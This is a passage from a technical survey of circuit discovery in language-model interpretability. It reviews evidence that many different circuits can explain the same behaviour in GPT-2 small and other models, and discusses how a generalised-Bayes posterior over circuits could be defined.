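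More informative experiments can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two routes, A and B, that both carry the input X. The network outputs 1 if either route carries a 1. On ordinary inputs, each route alone predicts the output perfectly, and a preference that treats the two alike gives no reason to pick one over the other. But if the analyst forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both routes predicts all the results.

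The blog post *how far can observation take us* replicated the non-uniqueness result in a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons were perfectly accurate in isolation, and each set worked with several arrangements of edges, some with the same number of edges but different graphs. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using inputs far outside the normal range separated the two leading candidates.

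A follow-up, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped activations between clean and corrupted runs. Several candidates scored perfectly when the swap involved the circuit itself, but one set of neurons scored highest when it involved everything outside the circuit, because activations there can reveal a second route that the circuit omits. The leading arrangements of edges between those neurons all had the same score, so the experiment narrowed down the neurons but not the connections between them.

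### What makes small networks more or less ambiguous

The 2026 workshop paper *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied the architecture and training of small networks on Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but their circuits became more redundant.

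These results suggest that more circuits fit a network when it has more capacity than its task needs. If the same is true of language models, especially many circuits should fit their behavior on narrow tasks. But the results come from Boolean networks of a few neurons, which are weak evidence about language models.

The training data also affect how well tests can distinguish between circuits. The XOR network described above was trained on noisy inputs. When another was trained without noise, the tests separated its circuits more clearly, but which circuit was best depended on the test. One candidate tolerated noise better, while another did better on inputs outside the training range.

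### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so Chen and colleagues searched for alternatives instead. Their study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on a switch-optimising method called DiscoGP. Each edge e has an adjustable number *l*ₑ. A function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the edge tends to stay open. After one search has found a set of edges R, the next search minimises

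loss = fidelity loss + λₛ × sparsity loss + λ꜀ × completeness loss + λₒ × overlap loss

overlap loss = (1/|E|) × sum of σ(*l*ₑ) over the edges in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the full graph. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, the sparsity term penalises open edges, and the completeness term penalises solutions that leave the rest of the network able to do the task. The overlap term is new. It makes previously selected edges costly, which pushes the search towards a different solution. The λs set the relative importance of the terms.

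Chen and colleagues call the results sheaves, which are circuits that also work in isolation, with every other edge set to zero. Ordinary circuits may depend on the average or corrupted signals that ablation leaves in the rest of the network.

On indirect object identification, the method found two sheaves that both chose the right name every time:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
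| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy in isolation | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap was small, but it was about double the chance level, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an index of 1.9%.

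On eight other test sets, the method again found pairs of sheaves with accuracies between 91% and 100%. Seven of the sets test grammar, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing", and the eighth tests completing Python documentation. The sheaves in each pair overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%. When Chen and colleagues removed the overlap penalty and changed only the random starting point, the overlap rose to between 18.5% and 26.4%. An analyst who ran an ordinary search twice could easily take that much overlap as a sign that the method was converging on one answer.

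The sheaves share a larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges. The pair for indirect object identification had 64% of its nodes in common, but about 54% would be expected by chance because each sheaf includes around 70% of all nodes. The documentation pair had 93% in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites related evidence from GPT-2 Medium, where the circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their most important attention heads. Claims about which heads matter may therefore be more stable than claims about how they connect.

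The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing sheaf A leaves all but 96 of B's edges in place, yet the network drops to 46.2%, about what guessing would achieve. If B were a complete second route, the network should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or the remaining edges outside B interfere with it once A is gone. The results show that two different sets of edges can each do the task in isolation, but they don't establish Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the intact network runs both side by side.

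### What twenty searches had in common

Chen and colleagues then ran twenty searches for each task. With the overlap penalty, the sheaves for indirect object identification averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, 11 of which appeared in all twenty sheaves. Without the penalty, 20 of the 6,560 edges used appeared in all twenty.

The ratio of shared to total edges was therefore only 0.15% with the penalty. This ratio tends to fall as sheaves are added, because each one can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. It is more informative that any edges were shared at all, since three random sets of this size would share less than one edge on average, and twenty would share essentially none. The intersection fell from 213 edges after two searches to 41 after five and 17 after eleven. It reached 11 at the sixteenth search and stayed there, even though the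 method discouraged reuse.

In MEG terms, the sheaves vary greatly but share a small feature. They are a candidate set rather than a posterior ensemble, because the search favoured unusual solutions.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, another small language model. With the penalty, the twenty sheaves for each task shared between 4 and 87 edges. They were less accurate than those in GPT-2, averaging between 80% and 93% depending on the task, so this is weaker evidence that many good circuits exist.

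### A circuit with three edges

The 11 shared edges could do the task on their own with over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues searched these edges exhaustively for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found one with three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of an attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. On its own, this circuit produced the right name 86.7% of the time.

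They then removed these edges from the otherwise intact network:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, but the network fails without at least two of them. Its accuracy then falls well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually picks the wrong name. This pattern is odd for a simple chain, where cutting one link should stop the signal as completely as cutting two. The edges must interact with the rest of the network in some other way.

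The three edges at first seemed necessary as a group. Removing them from the sheaves found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and no search that excluded them found a circuit with accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues then split the task by whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. For each half, they found sparse, accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. They concluded that the edges had seemed necessary only because the task combined both kinds of sentence.

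A circuit can also get this result without detecting which name is repeated. If the correct name always comes first, copying the first name gives the right answer every time, and copying the second name works in the other half. Success on each half separately is therefore poor evidence that a circuit can do the original task.

The three-edge circuit may itself owe its success to zero-ablation. The head receives a signal only through its value input. Its query and key inputs carry nothing that depends on the text, so it should attend evenly to all positions. Wang and colleagues had found that this head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) lowers the scores of the names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the repeated name's score most, because that name appears twice, and the correct name would come out ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer without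 the steps that detect repetition and direct attention in the intact network, where the same head normally lowers the correct name's score.

### The mathematical argument for multiplicity

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect large networks to contain different circuits with the same behaviour. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of these amounts. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable sums, at least two sets must have nearly the same sum. If there are enough sets, two with nearly the same sum will also have few edges in common.

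Small differences in the sum may not change the answer. Suppose the full network scores the correct name 3 points above any other word, and a circuit's score for each word is within 1 point of the full network's score for that word. The gap can then shrink by at most 2 points, so the circuit still picks the correct name.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The proof leaves out the normalisation steps in real transformers and treats the effects of edges as approximately linear, which may not hold when a circuit removes 97% of the graph. The counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, which could also be true of two useless circuits. The proof separately assumes that both circuits are close to the full network.

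The guarantee also weakens as the circuits have to match more output scores. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each additional score to match, on any prompt, at least doubles the number of distinguishable sums that the proof allows for. Beyond 156 scores, there are more possible sums than circuits, and the proof no longer guarantees a match. The finer graph with 32,491 edges raises this limit but does not remove it. The theorem thus describes one way that many circuits could fit one network, but the evidence that this happens in practice comes from the experiments.

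### How much depends on the ablation and the target

Two choices in the main experiments make it easier for different circuits to pass. Zero-ablation puts the network in a state it never enters in normal use, so a circuit may succeed through a computation that the intact network does not perform. The accuracy measure also counts an answer as correct whenever the correct name scores higher than the other one, whether by 3 points or by 0.01.

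Chen and colleagues varied both the ablation and the target on indirect object identification, using two other discovery methods. Interchange ablation replaces a removed edge's signal with its value from a corrupted prompt instead of with zero. A task target scores the circuit only on choosing the right name, while a full-output target scores it on matching the network's probabilities for every word.

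| Method | Ablation | Target | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Zero | Full output | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC | Interchange | Full output | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | Interchange | Task | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | Interchange | Full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |

With ACDC, changing from zero-ablation to interchange ablation raised the proportion of edges in use that appeared in every circuit from 4% to 29%. With Edge Pruning, a switch-optimising method, changing from the task target to the full output had a similar effect. Ablation type and target therefore each account for much of the multiplicity but not all of it, because even under the stricter conditions most of the edges in use did not appear in every circuit. Overlap can also be low without zero-ablation, as it was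 when Edge Pruning used the task target with interchange ablation.

Chen and colleagues interpret the greater agreement under the full-output target as a kind of illusion, in which the search retains edges that preserve the overall output but have little to do with the task. Equally, the task target may be too weak to identify what the network does. Which view is right depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. More circuits can reproduce the network's ranking of "Mary" above "John" than can reproduce everything the network predicts at that point. A Bayesian analysis would have to make the choice of target explicit in the likelihood.

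### Groups of neurons that can change an answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) extended exhaustive testing to pretrained language models by limiting each search to 12 selected neurons, which have only 4,096 subsets. The experiments did not examine the connections between neurons.

The first experiment gives another reason to be cautious about zero-ablation. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly constant across questions. The model relied on the neurons' usual level, but there was no sign that they carried information about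 any particular city.

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step's answer is Simba, and the correct final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question, and the model then often answered "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer score higher in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never did.

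Usually a few of the 12 neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model's original margin was below 4 points, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. It is plausible, though, because a small change is enough to reverse a small margin, and many different groups of neurons can produce one.

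More circuits may be able to reproduce a model's answer when the model is confident, because a larger margin lets a circuit lose more of the network's signal and still choose the right name. Confidence could have the opposite effect on the neurons that change the answer, making them look unique.

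## How circuits change with the data and the analyst's settings

Chen and colleagues found different circuits by penalising overlap with earlier ones. Circuits also change when researchers repeat an ordinary search with other prompts or settings, for three possible reasons. Edge scores are averages over a limited number of prompts, so they contain sampling noise. Different methods and settings can identify different edges as important. And the network may process some prompts differently from others.

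None of these proves non-identifiability, where even unlimited evidence would not single out one explanation. Sampling noise shrinks with more prompts. Two methods can disagree because one is inaccurate, or because they are used to answer different questions, each with a single right answer. A network that handles two kinds of prompt differently may still have exactly one circuit for each kind.

Finding the same circuit in every sample of prompts does not prove that it is the only one. If two routes are each sufficient for a behaviour, ACDC deletes the one it reaches first and keeps the other. Because it visits edges in a fixed order, it would return the same route for every sample, even though the deleted route works equally well.

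### Noise in the edge scores

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026) measures how much circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by patching it on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. Attribution patching, which approximates these effects using gradients, generally gave smaller scores, but their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

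Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the cutoff allows only the higher-ranked one into the circuit. If their effects vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, a circuit based on averages over 100 prompts includes the wrong edge 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 36%. With 10,000 prompts, the circuit almost always includes the right edge either way.

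The exact effects contain no measurement error, so they vary only because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. This variation causes sampling noise only when an analyst estimates the average over all prompts from a limited number of them. The approximation adds errors, and using more prompts will not remove errors that are always in the same direction.

### What resampling does to a circuit

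Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits with EAP-IG, the refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. They used three tasks (indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). For each combination they made 100 bootstrap resamples, each the same size as the original data set. Prompts are drawn at random with replacement, so some appear several times in a resample and about 37% of the original prompts are left out. In other experiments they generated new data sets or paraphrased the prompts.

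| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 have about 72% of their edges in common. At 0.790 they have about 88%.

Surprisingly, reshuffling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. The rows are not quite comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject–verb agreement. But the gap remains for the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments cover, where the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

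The poor quality of the circuits is a bigger problem. On indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different output from the network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new data sets. Circuits this inaccurate explain little, so their instability is weak evidence about how many good explanations exist. GPT-2 small provides better evidence, because its bootstrap circuits for the same task had an error of 11% and still overlapped by only 0.67.

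Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 corresponds to replacing one edge in nine. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passed, with an index of 1.00. With the usual settings, that circuit consists of a single edge. Another variant of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 21 edges for the same task, without that edge and with slightly lower error (5% instead of 6%). A circuit can therefore pass the stability test even though a completely different one performs as well.

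### Changes of method and setting

Changing the settings often had a larger effect than changing the prompts. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one variant of EAP-IG found 20 edges and another found five. The two circuits shared only one edge, giving an overlap index of 0.042, yet their errors were 11% and 10%. The low overlap is partly due to size, since the index for a five-edge circuit and a 20-edge one cannot exceed 0.25. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some setting changes reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on indirect object identification.

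However, the variation was confined to a small share of the network's edges. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by changing several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of them.

Some settings affect only how well the analyst estimates a quantity. Attribution patching and exact patching are both meant to measure the effect of replacing one signal, so if they disagree, the exact result is right. Other settings change which quantity is being estimated. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise of different strengths, and the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. There is no reason why these circuits should be the same, since the edges that matter for a small disturbance may differ from those that matter for a large one.

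The choice of method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. They used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and treated a circuit as a set of heads and MLPs. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

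Li and Subramani's results also show that a component can recur without being specific to the task. For a typical task, the components that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt EAP-IG circuits made up an average of 89% of each circuit. But ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. When they looked at individual neurons instead, the circuits were more specific to their tasks, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of each circuit.

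The widest test of settings uses the running example. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) set the analysis plan in advance and tried 15,840 combinations of discovery method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size rule, wording and random seed on GPT-2 small. About half produced a circuit that met the size rule, and the median overlap between these circuits was 0.04. Mahale also described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. These descriptions differed for 73% of pairs. Holding the metric fixed reduced this to 59%, but holding the seed fixed, which keeps the sample of prompts the same, left it at 73%.

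These figures overstate the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot overlap by more than 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most important. The figure for random circuits of matching size was 38%, so the searches had found something real. But analysts with different settings would often have described it differently.

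### A less noisy estimator

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the noise to the way EAP-IG averages gradients. The method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and records the gradient at each step. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the signal moved during that step:

EAP-IG score = total change in the signal × average gradient

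CEAP score = sum over the steps of (change in the signal during the step × gradient at that step)

Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first step and from 0.1 to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 10 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 5.5 = 5.5. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. This is the true change in the output if the gradient is constant within each step and nothing else affects the output. EAP-IG's result is too high because it weights both gradients equally, even though the signal rose by only 0.1 while the gradient was 10.

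Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the true effect of patching them, whereas EAP-IG may not. The proof does not guarantee the right ranking in real transformers, which combine signals in more complicated ways. The researchers therefore drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, using four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful, so some of the instability came from the estimator, not the network.

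They also found that some apparent failures of a circuit come from how researchers calculate faithfulness. The score divides by the difference between the network's behaviour on the clean and corrupted prompts. If a circuit misses the network's output by 0.1, the relative error is 10% when that difference is 1, but 2,000% when it is 0.005. A likelihood based on this ratio would give enormous weight to prompts on which the network barely shows the behaviour.

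### Prompts that need different circuits

Even with better estimates, circuits differ between kinds of prompt. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written from many templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks and in the larger Pythia-160M.

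The circuit for indirect object identification also depends on the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used a different method to trace a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits split cleanly by whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence, while other differences in wording had no clear effect. When Chen and colleagues had split the task the same way, their three-edge circuit was no longer necessary.

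Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. But there may be far fewer circuits than phrasings. Their 30 templates for subject–verb agreement produced only two main groups. It is still unknown whether new templates would keep adding groups.

A high faithfulness score does not reveal that a circuit combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

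| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is largely a union of the two single-task circuits, although it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit.

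Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as sentences with two or three people, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. A circuit failed if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The seven are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because success in one direction could also mean that one mechanism includes the other. Edge overlap would have been a poor guide to transfer, since its median was 0.45 for the seven pairs and 0.54 for the pairs that transferred in both directions.

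The researchers address this by grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar patterns of important edges, and runs an ordinary search on each cluster. Clustering largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest pairs. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits each worked on a different variant, while random groups of prompts showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to set the number of clusters by hand for these tests because the automatic rule created too many. Clustering can suggest where mechanisms differ, but the transfer test is needed to confirm it.

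### Different circuits that perform alike

In other cases, circuits that look different do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and must continue with D. The prompts used words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or a mixture of them. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

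In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 overlap between circuits from different samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Circuits from different samples of the same band also scored about as well on each other's prompts as on their own. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

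The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, with the first token determining which rule applied. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLPs. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and worked on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211 and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

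Mahale's results seem to contradict the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. The circuits in that study showed almost no tendency to succeed on the same prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Many of the circuits performed poorly, and the smallest chose the right name 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. Circuits that guess would not be expected to agree, but kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger circuits, which were up to 95% accurate.

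The Pythia circuits matched in whether they answered a prompt correctly in 78% to 93% of cases, which is about what unrelated errors would produce. In the four larger models, the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, and two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts. The experiments therefore show that the circuits have similar accuracy across samples and bands, but not that they make the same mistakes. The experiments also covered a narrower range of settings than Mahale's. The researchers mainly used ACDC, and repeated their core tests with neighbouring thresholds and with EAP-IG.

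Equal performance by several circuits on the same test comes closer to showing non-identifiability than instability does. But a new intervention might still distinguish circuits that perform equally well on the tests run so far. The Pythia study also does not show that the network contains several independent routes. Showing this would require ablating different circuits separately and together.

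The choice of edges matters more for some uses of a circuit than for others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to calculate a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Across different samples of prompts, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors were nearly identical because averaging over many features made the exact choice of edges unimportant.

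### What belongs in the posterior

A posterior over circuits should describe uncertainty about which circuit explains a behaviour on one kind of prompt, with the ablation and measure of success fixed. It should include sampling noise, which should shrink as the analyst adds prompts, and the error of a gradient approximation, which the analyst could estimate by measuring some edges exactly. It should also include structurally different circuits that fit the same results equally well, until an intervention distinguishes between them. None of these studies computes such a posterior.

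Méloux and colleagues call their bootstrap circuits a first approximation of a distribution over circuits. These circuits show the effect of sampling noise, but they can miss alternatives that the algorithm never selects, as with the single-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement. They also reflect any consistent error in the scores.

When a setting changes the question, each choice of that setting needs its own posterior. Averaging over the unknown noise level makes sense in MEG because the noise has some true level, but there is no true type of ablation to be uncertain about. Averaging the results for zero-ablation and interchange ablation would give probabilities that answer neither question.

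If the network uses different mechanisms for different groups of prompts, each group needs its own circuit and posterior. For example, an edge might be essential when the correct name comes first and unused when it comes second. If the analyst pooled equal numbers of circuits from the two groups, the edge would appear in 50% of them. An edge would also appear in 50% of circuits if the data left it equally likely to be in or out of the circuit on every prompt. More data could resolve that uncertainty, but the first edge would stay at 50% in the pooled circuits. If it is unclear which prompts belong together, the analyst can treat the grouping as another unknown in the model.

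## Defining a prior and a likelihood over circuits

An analyst who has fixed the prompts, the ablation and the measure of success still needs a prior and a likelihood to compute a posterior. Méloux and colleagues propose that a discovery method return a posterior distribution over graphs instead of one subgraph. They suggest adapting Bayesian structure learning, which infers a graph of dependencies between variables from data, but they do not work out a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and sets out the parts that such a model would need.

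### Explanations as answers to queries

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analyses of the time still found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability methods can produce similar false findings. It proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers fit to data like any other statistical model. An interpretability task then has three parts:

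- μ, a probability distribution over queries. A query is a question with a definite answer, such as what the network would output if one head's signal were zero.
- ℰ, the set of explanations the analyst is willing to consider, such as all subgraphs of the computation graph.
- D, a measure of the discrepancy between two answers.

The error of an explanation e is its average discrepancy:

L(e) = average of D(q(F), Sₑ(q)) over queries q drawn from μ

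Here F is the network together with the distribution of prompts, q(F) is its true answer to query q, and Sₑ(q) is the answer e predicts. Researchers can't ask every query, so they estimate L(e) from a sample of n queries.

The usual faithfulness test is a special case in which the query ablates everything outside the candidate circuit. In this test, D is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Conmy and colleagues averaged it over prompts in ACDC. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

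The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It also recommends reporting the lowest error, because a high value means that no admissible explanation fits well. Researchers can still choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer, but they have to state their choice, so readers can see, for example, that ℰ contained only a few candidates.

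The Bayesian version adds a prior π(e) and a likelihood P(T | e), where T is the record of queries and answers:

π(e | T) ∝ P(T | e) × π(e)

If several explanations fit equally well, the posterior stays spread over them. More informative queries concentrate it, and the analyst could choose each new query by how much it is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The paper mentions preferences for sparse or modular explanations as possible priors but gives no formula for the prior or the likelihood.

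### Replacing the likelihood with an error

In MEG, the likelihood comes from the sensor noise, which determines how probable a mismatch of a given size is. A neural network has no such noise, because apart from rounding it returns the same probabilities whenever it processes the same prompt. If a circuit predicts 0.8 for "Mary" and the network gives 0.9, then on a strict reading the circuit's likelihood is zero. Only the full network and any circuits that reproduce its outputs exactly would keep some posterior probability.

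Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a form of Bayes' rule that needs no probability model for the data. They replace the likelihood with a loss, which can be any suitable measure of how badly a candidate fits:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

The number w, which statisticians often call the learning rate, sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. To derive the formula, Bissiri and colleagues seek the distribution that best balances low expected loss against closeness to the prior. They also require that updating on two pieces of data in turn give the same result as updating on both at once, and prove that this requirement leads to the exponential form. Bayes' rule is the special case in which the loss is the negative logarithm of a true likelihood and w is 1. The formula also covers information that is not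 random, such as an expert's statement that a quantity is close to zero.

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies the same rule to another kind of explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for a model to reach a different decision. It warns that the theoretical guarantees for estimating a parameter this way may not extend to its posterior over changed inputs. For circuits, the rule is a proposal that still needs testing:

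weight of circuit C = prior(C) × exp(−β n D(C))

D(C) now stands for the circuit's average error over n queries, and β is the scale the analyst chooses. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the posterior probabilities.

When D is the KL divergence, β can be interpreted as the number of words drawn per prompt. Suppose the analyst draws one word for each prompt from the network's output probabilities. The circuit assigns each of these words a probability, which gives a true likelihood. On average, its logarithm equals −nD plus a constant that is the same for every circuit, which corresponds to β = 1. Drawing ten words per prompt corresponds to β = 10. But the analyst can read the probabilities directly and could draw any number of words, so this interpretation does not determine β.

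### Small differences in error become enormous odds

If two circuits have equal priors and errors of 0.010 and 0.012, the posterior odds in favour of the first are exp(βn × 0.002). With β = 1, the odds are about 7 to 1 after 1,000 queries and about 500 million to 1 after 10,000. Neither circuit is exact, and they are equally good for most purposes, but the larger data set leaves the second with almost no posterior probability.

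The analyst also chooses the number of queries. Ten trivial variants of each of 1,000 prompts make 10,000 queries without adding much information, yet they count as ten times the evidence in the formula. The odds depend only on the difference between the errors, so circuits with errors of 0.510 and 0.512 get the same odds as circuits with errors of 0.010 and 0.012. The posterior would be equally concentrated if every candidate were poor, so analysts should report the errors next to the probabilities.

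The odds also depend on which prompts are sampled. If the difference between the two circuits' errors has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, about two-thirds of samples of 1,000 prompts would give odds between 1.5 to 1 and 36 to 1. With 10,000 prompts, the same range runs from about 3 million to 1 to 72 billion to 1. The larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the difference but less stable odds, because the formula multiplies the difference by n.

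One remedy is to hold the product βn constant, so that the weights depend on the size of the errors and not on the number of prompts. If the analyst decides that a difference of 0.01 should shift the odds by 10 to 1, then βn = ln(10)/0.01, or about 230, and the odds between the two circuits become 1.6 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues describe this method of using a judgement about one comparison to set w for all the others.

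But these odds no longer reflect how many prompts the analyst used, so the posterior would look the same after 100 prompts as after 100,000. The analyst must then account for sampling noise separately, for example by repeating the calculation on bootstrap resamples of the prompts and averaging the resulting posteriors. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) lists a method of this kind, BayesBag, among existing remedies for models that do not fit the data exactly.

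### β compared with the noise level in MEG

If D is the average squared difference between two outputs, such as the circuit's and the network's logit differences, the generalised weight has the same form as a Gaussian likelihood with

β = 1/(2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Bissiri and colleagues arrive at the same value of w in their example with a squared loss. Setting β to 50 therefore has the same effect as assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and β = 0.5 the same effect as assuming a standard deviation of 1. In SESAME, changing the assumed noise level changed the number of sources from six to one, and a change in β could alter the size and number of probable circuits in a similar way.

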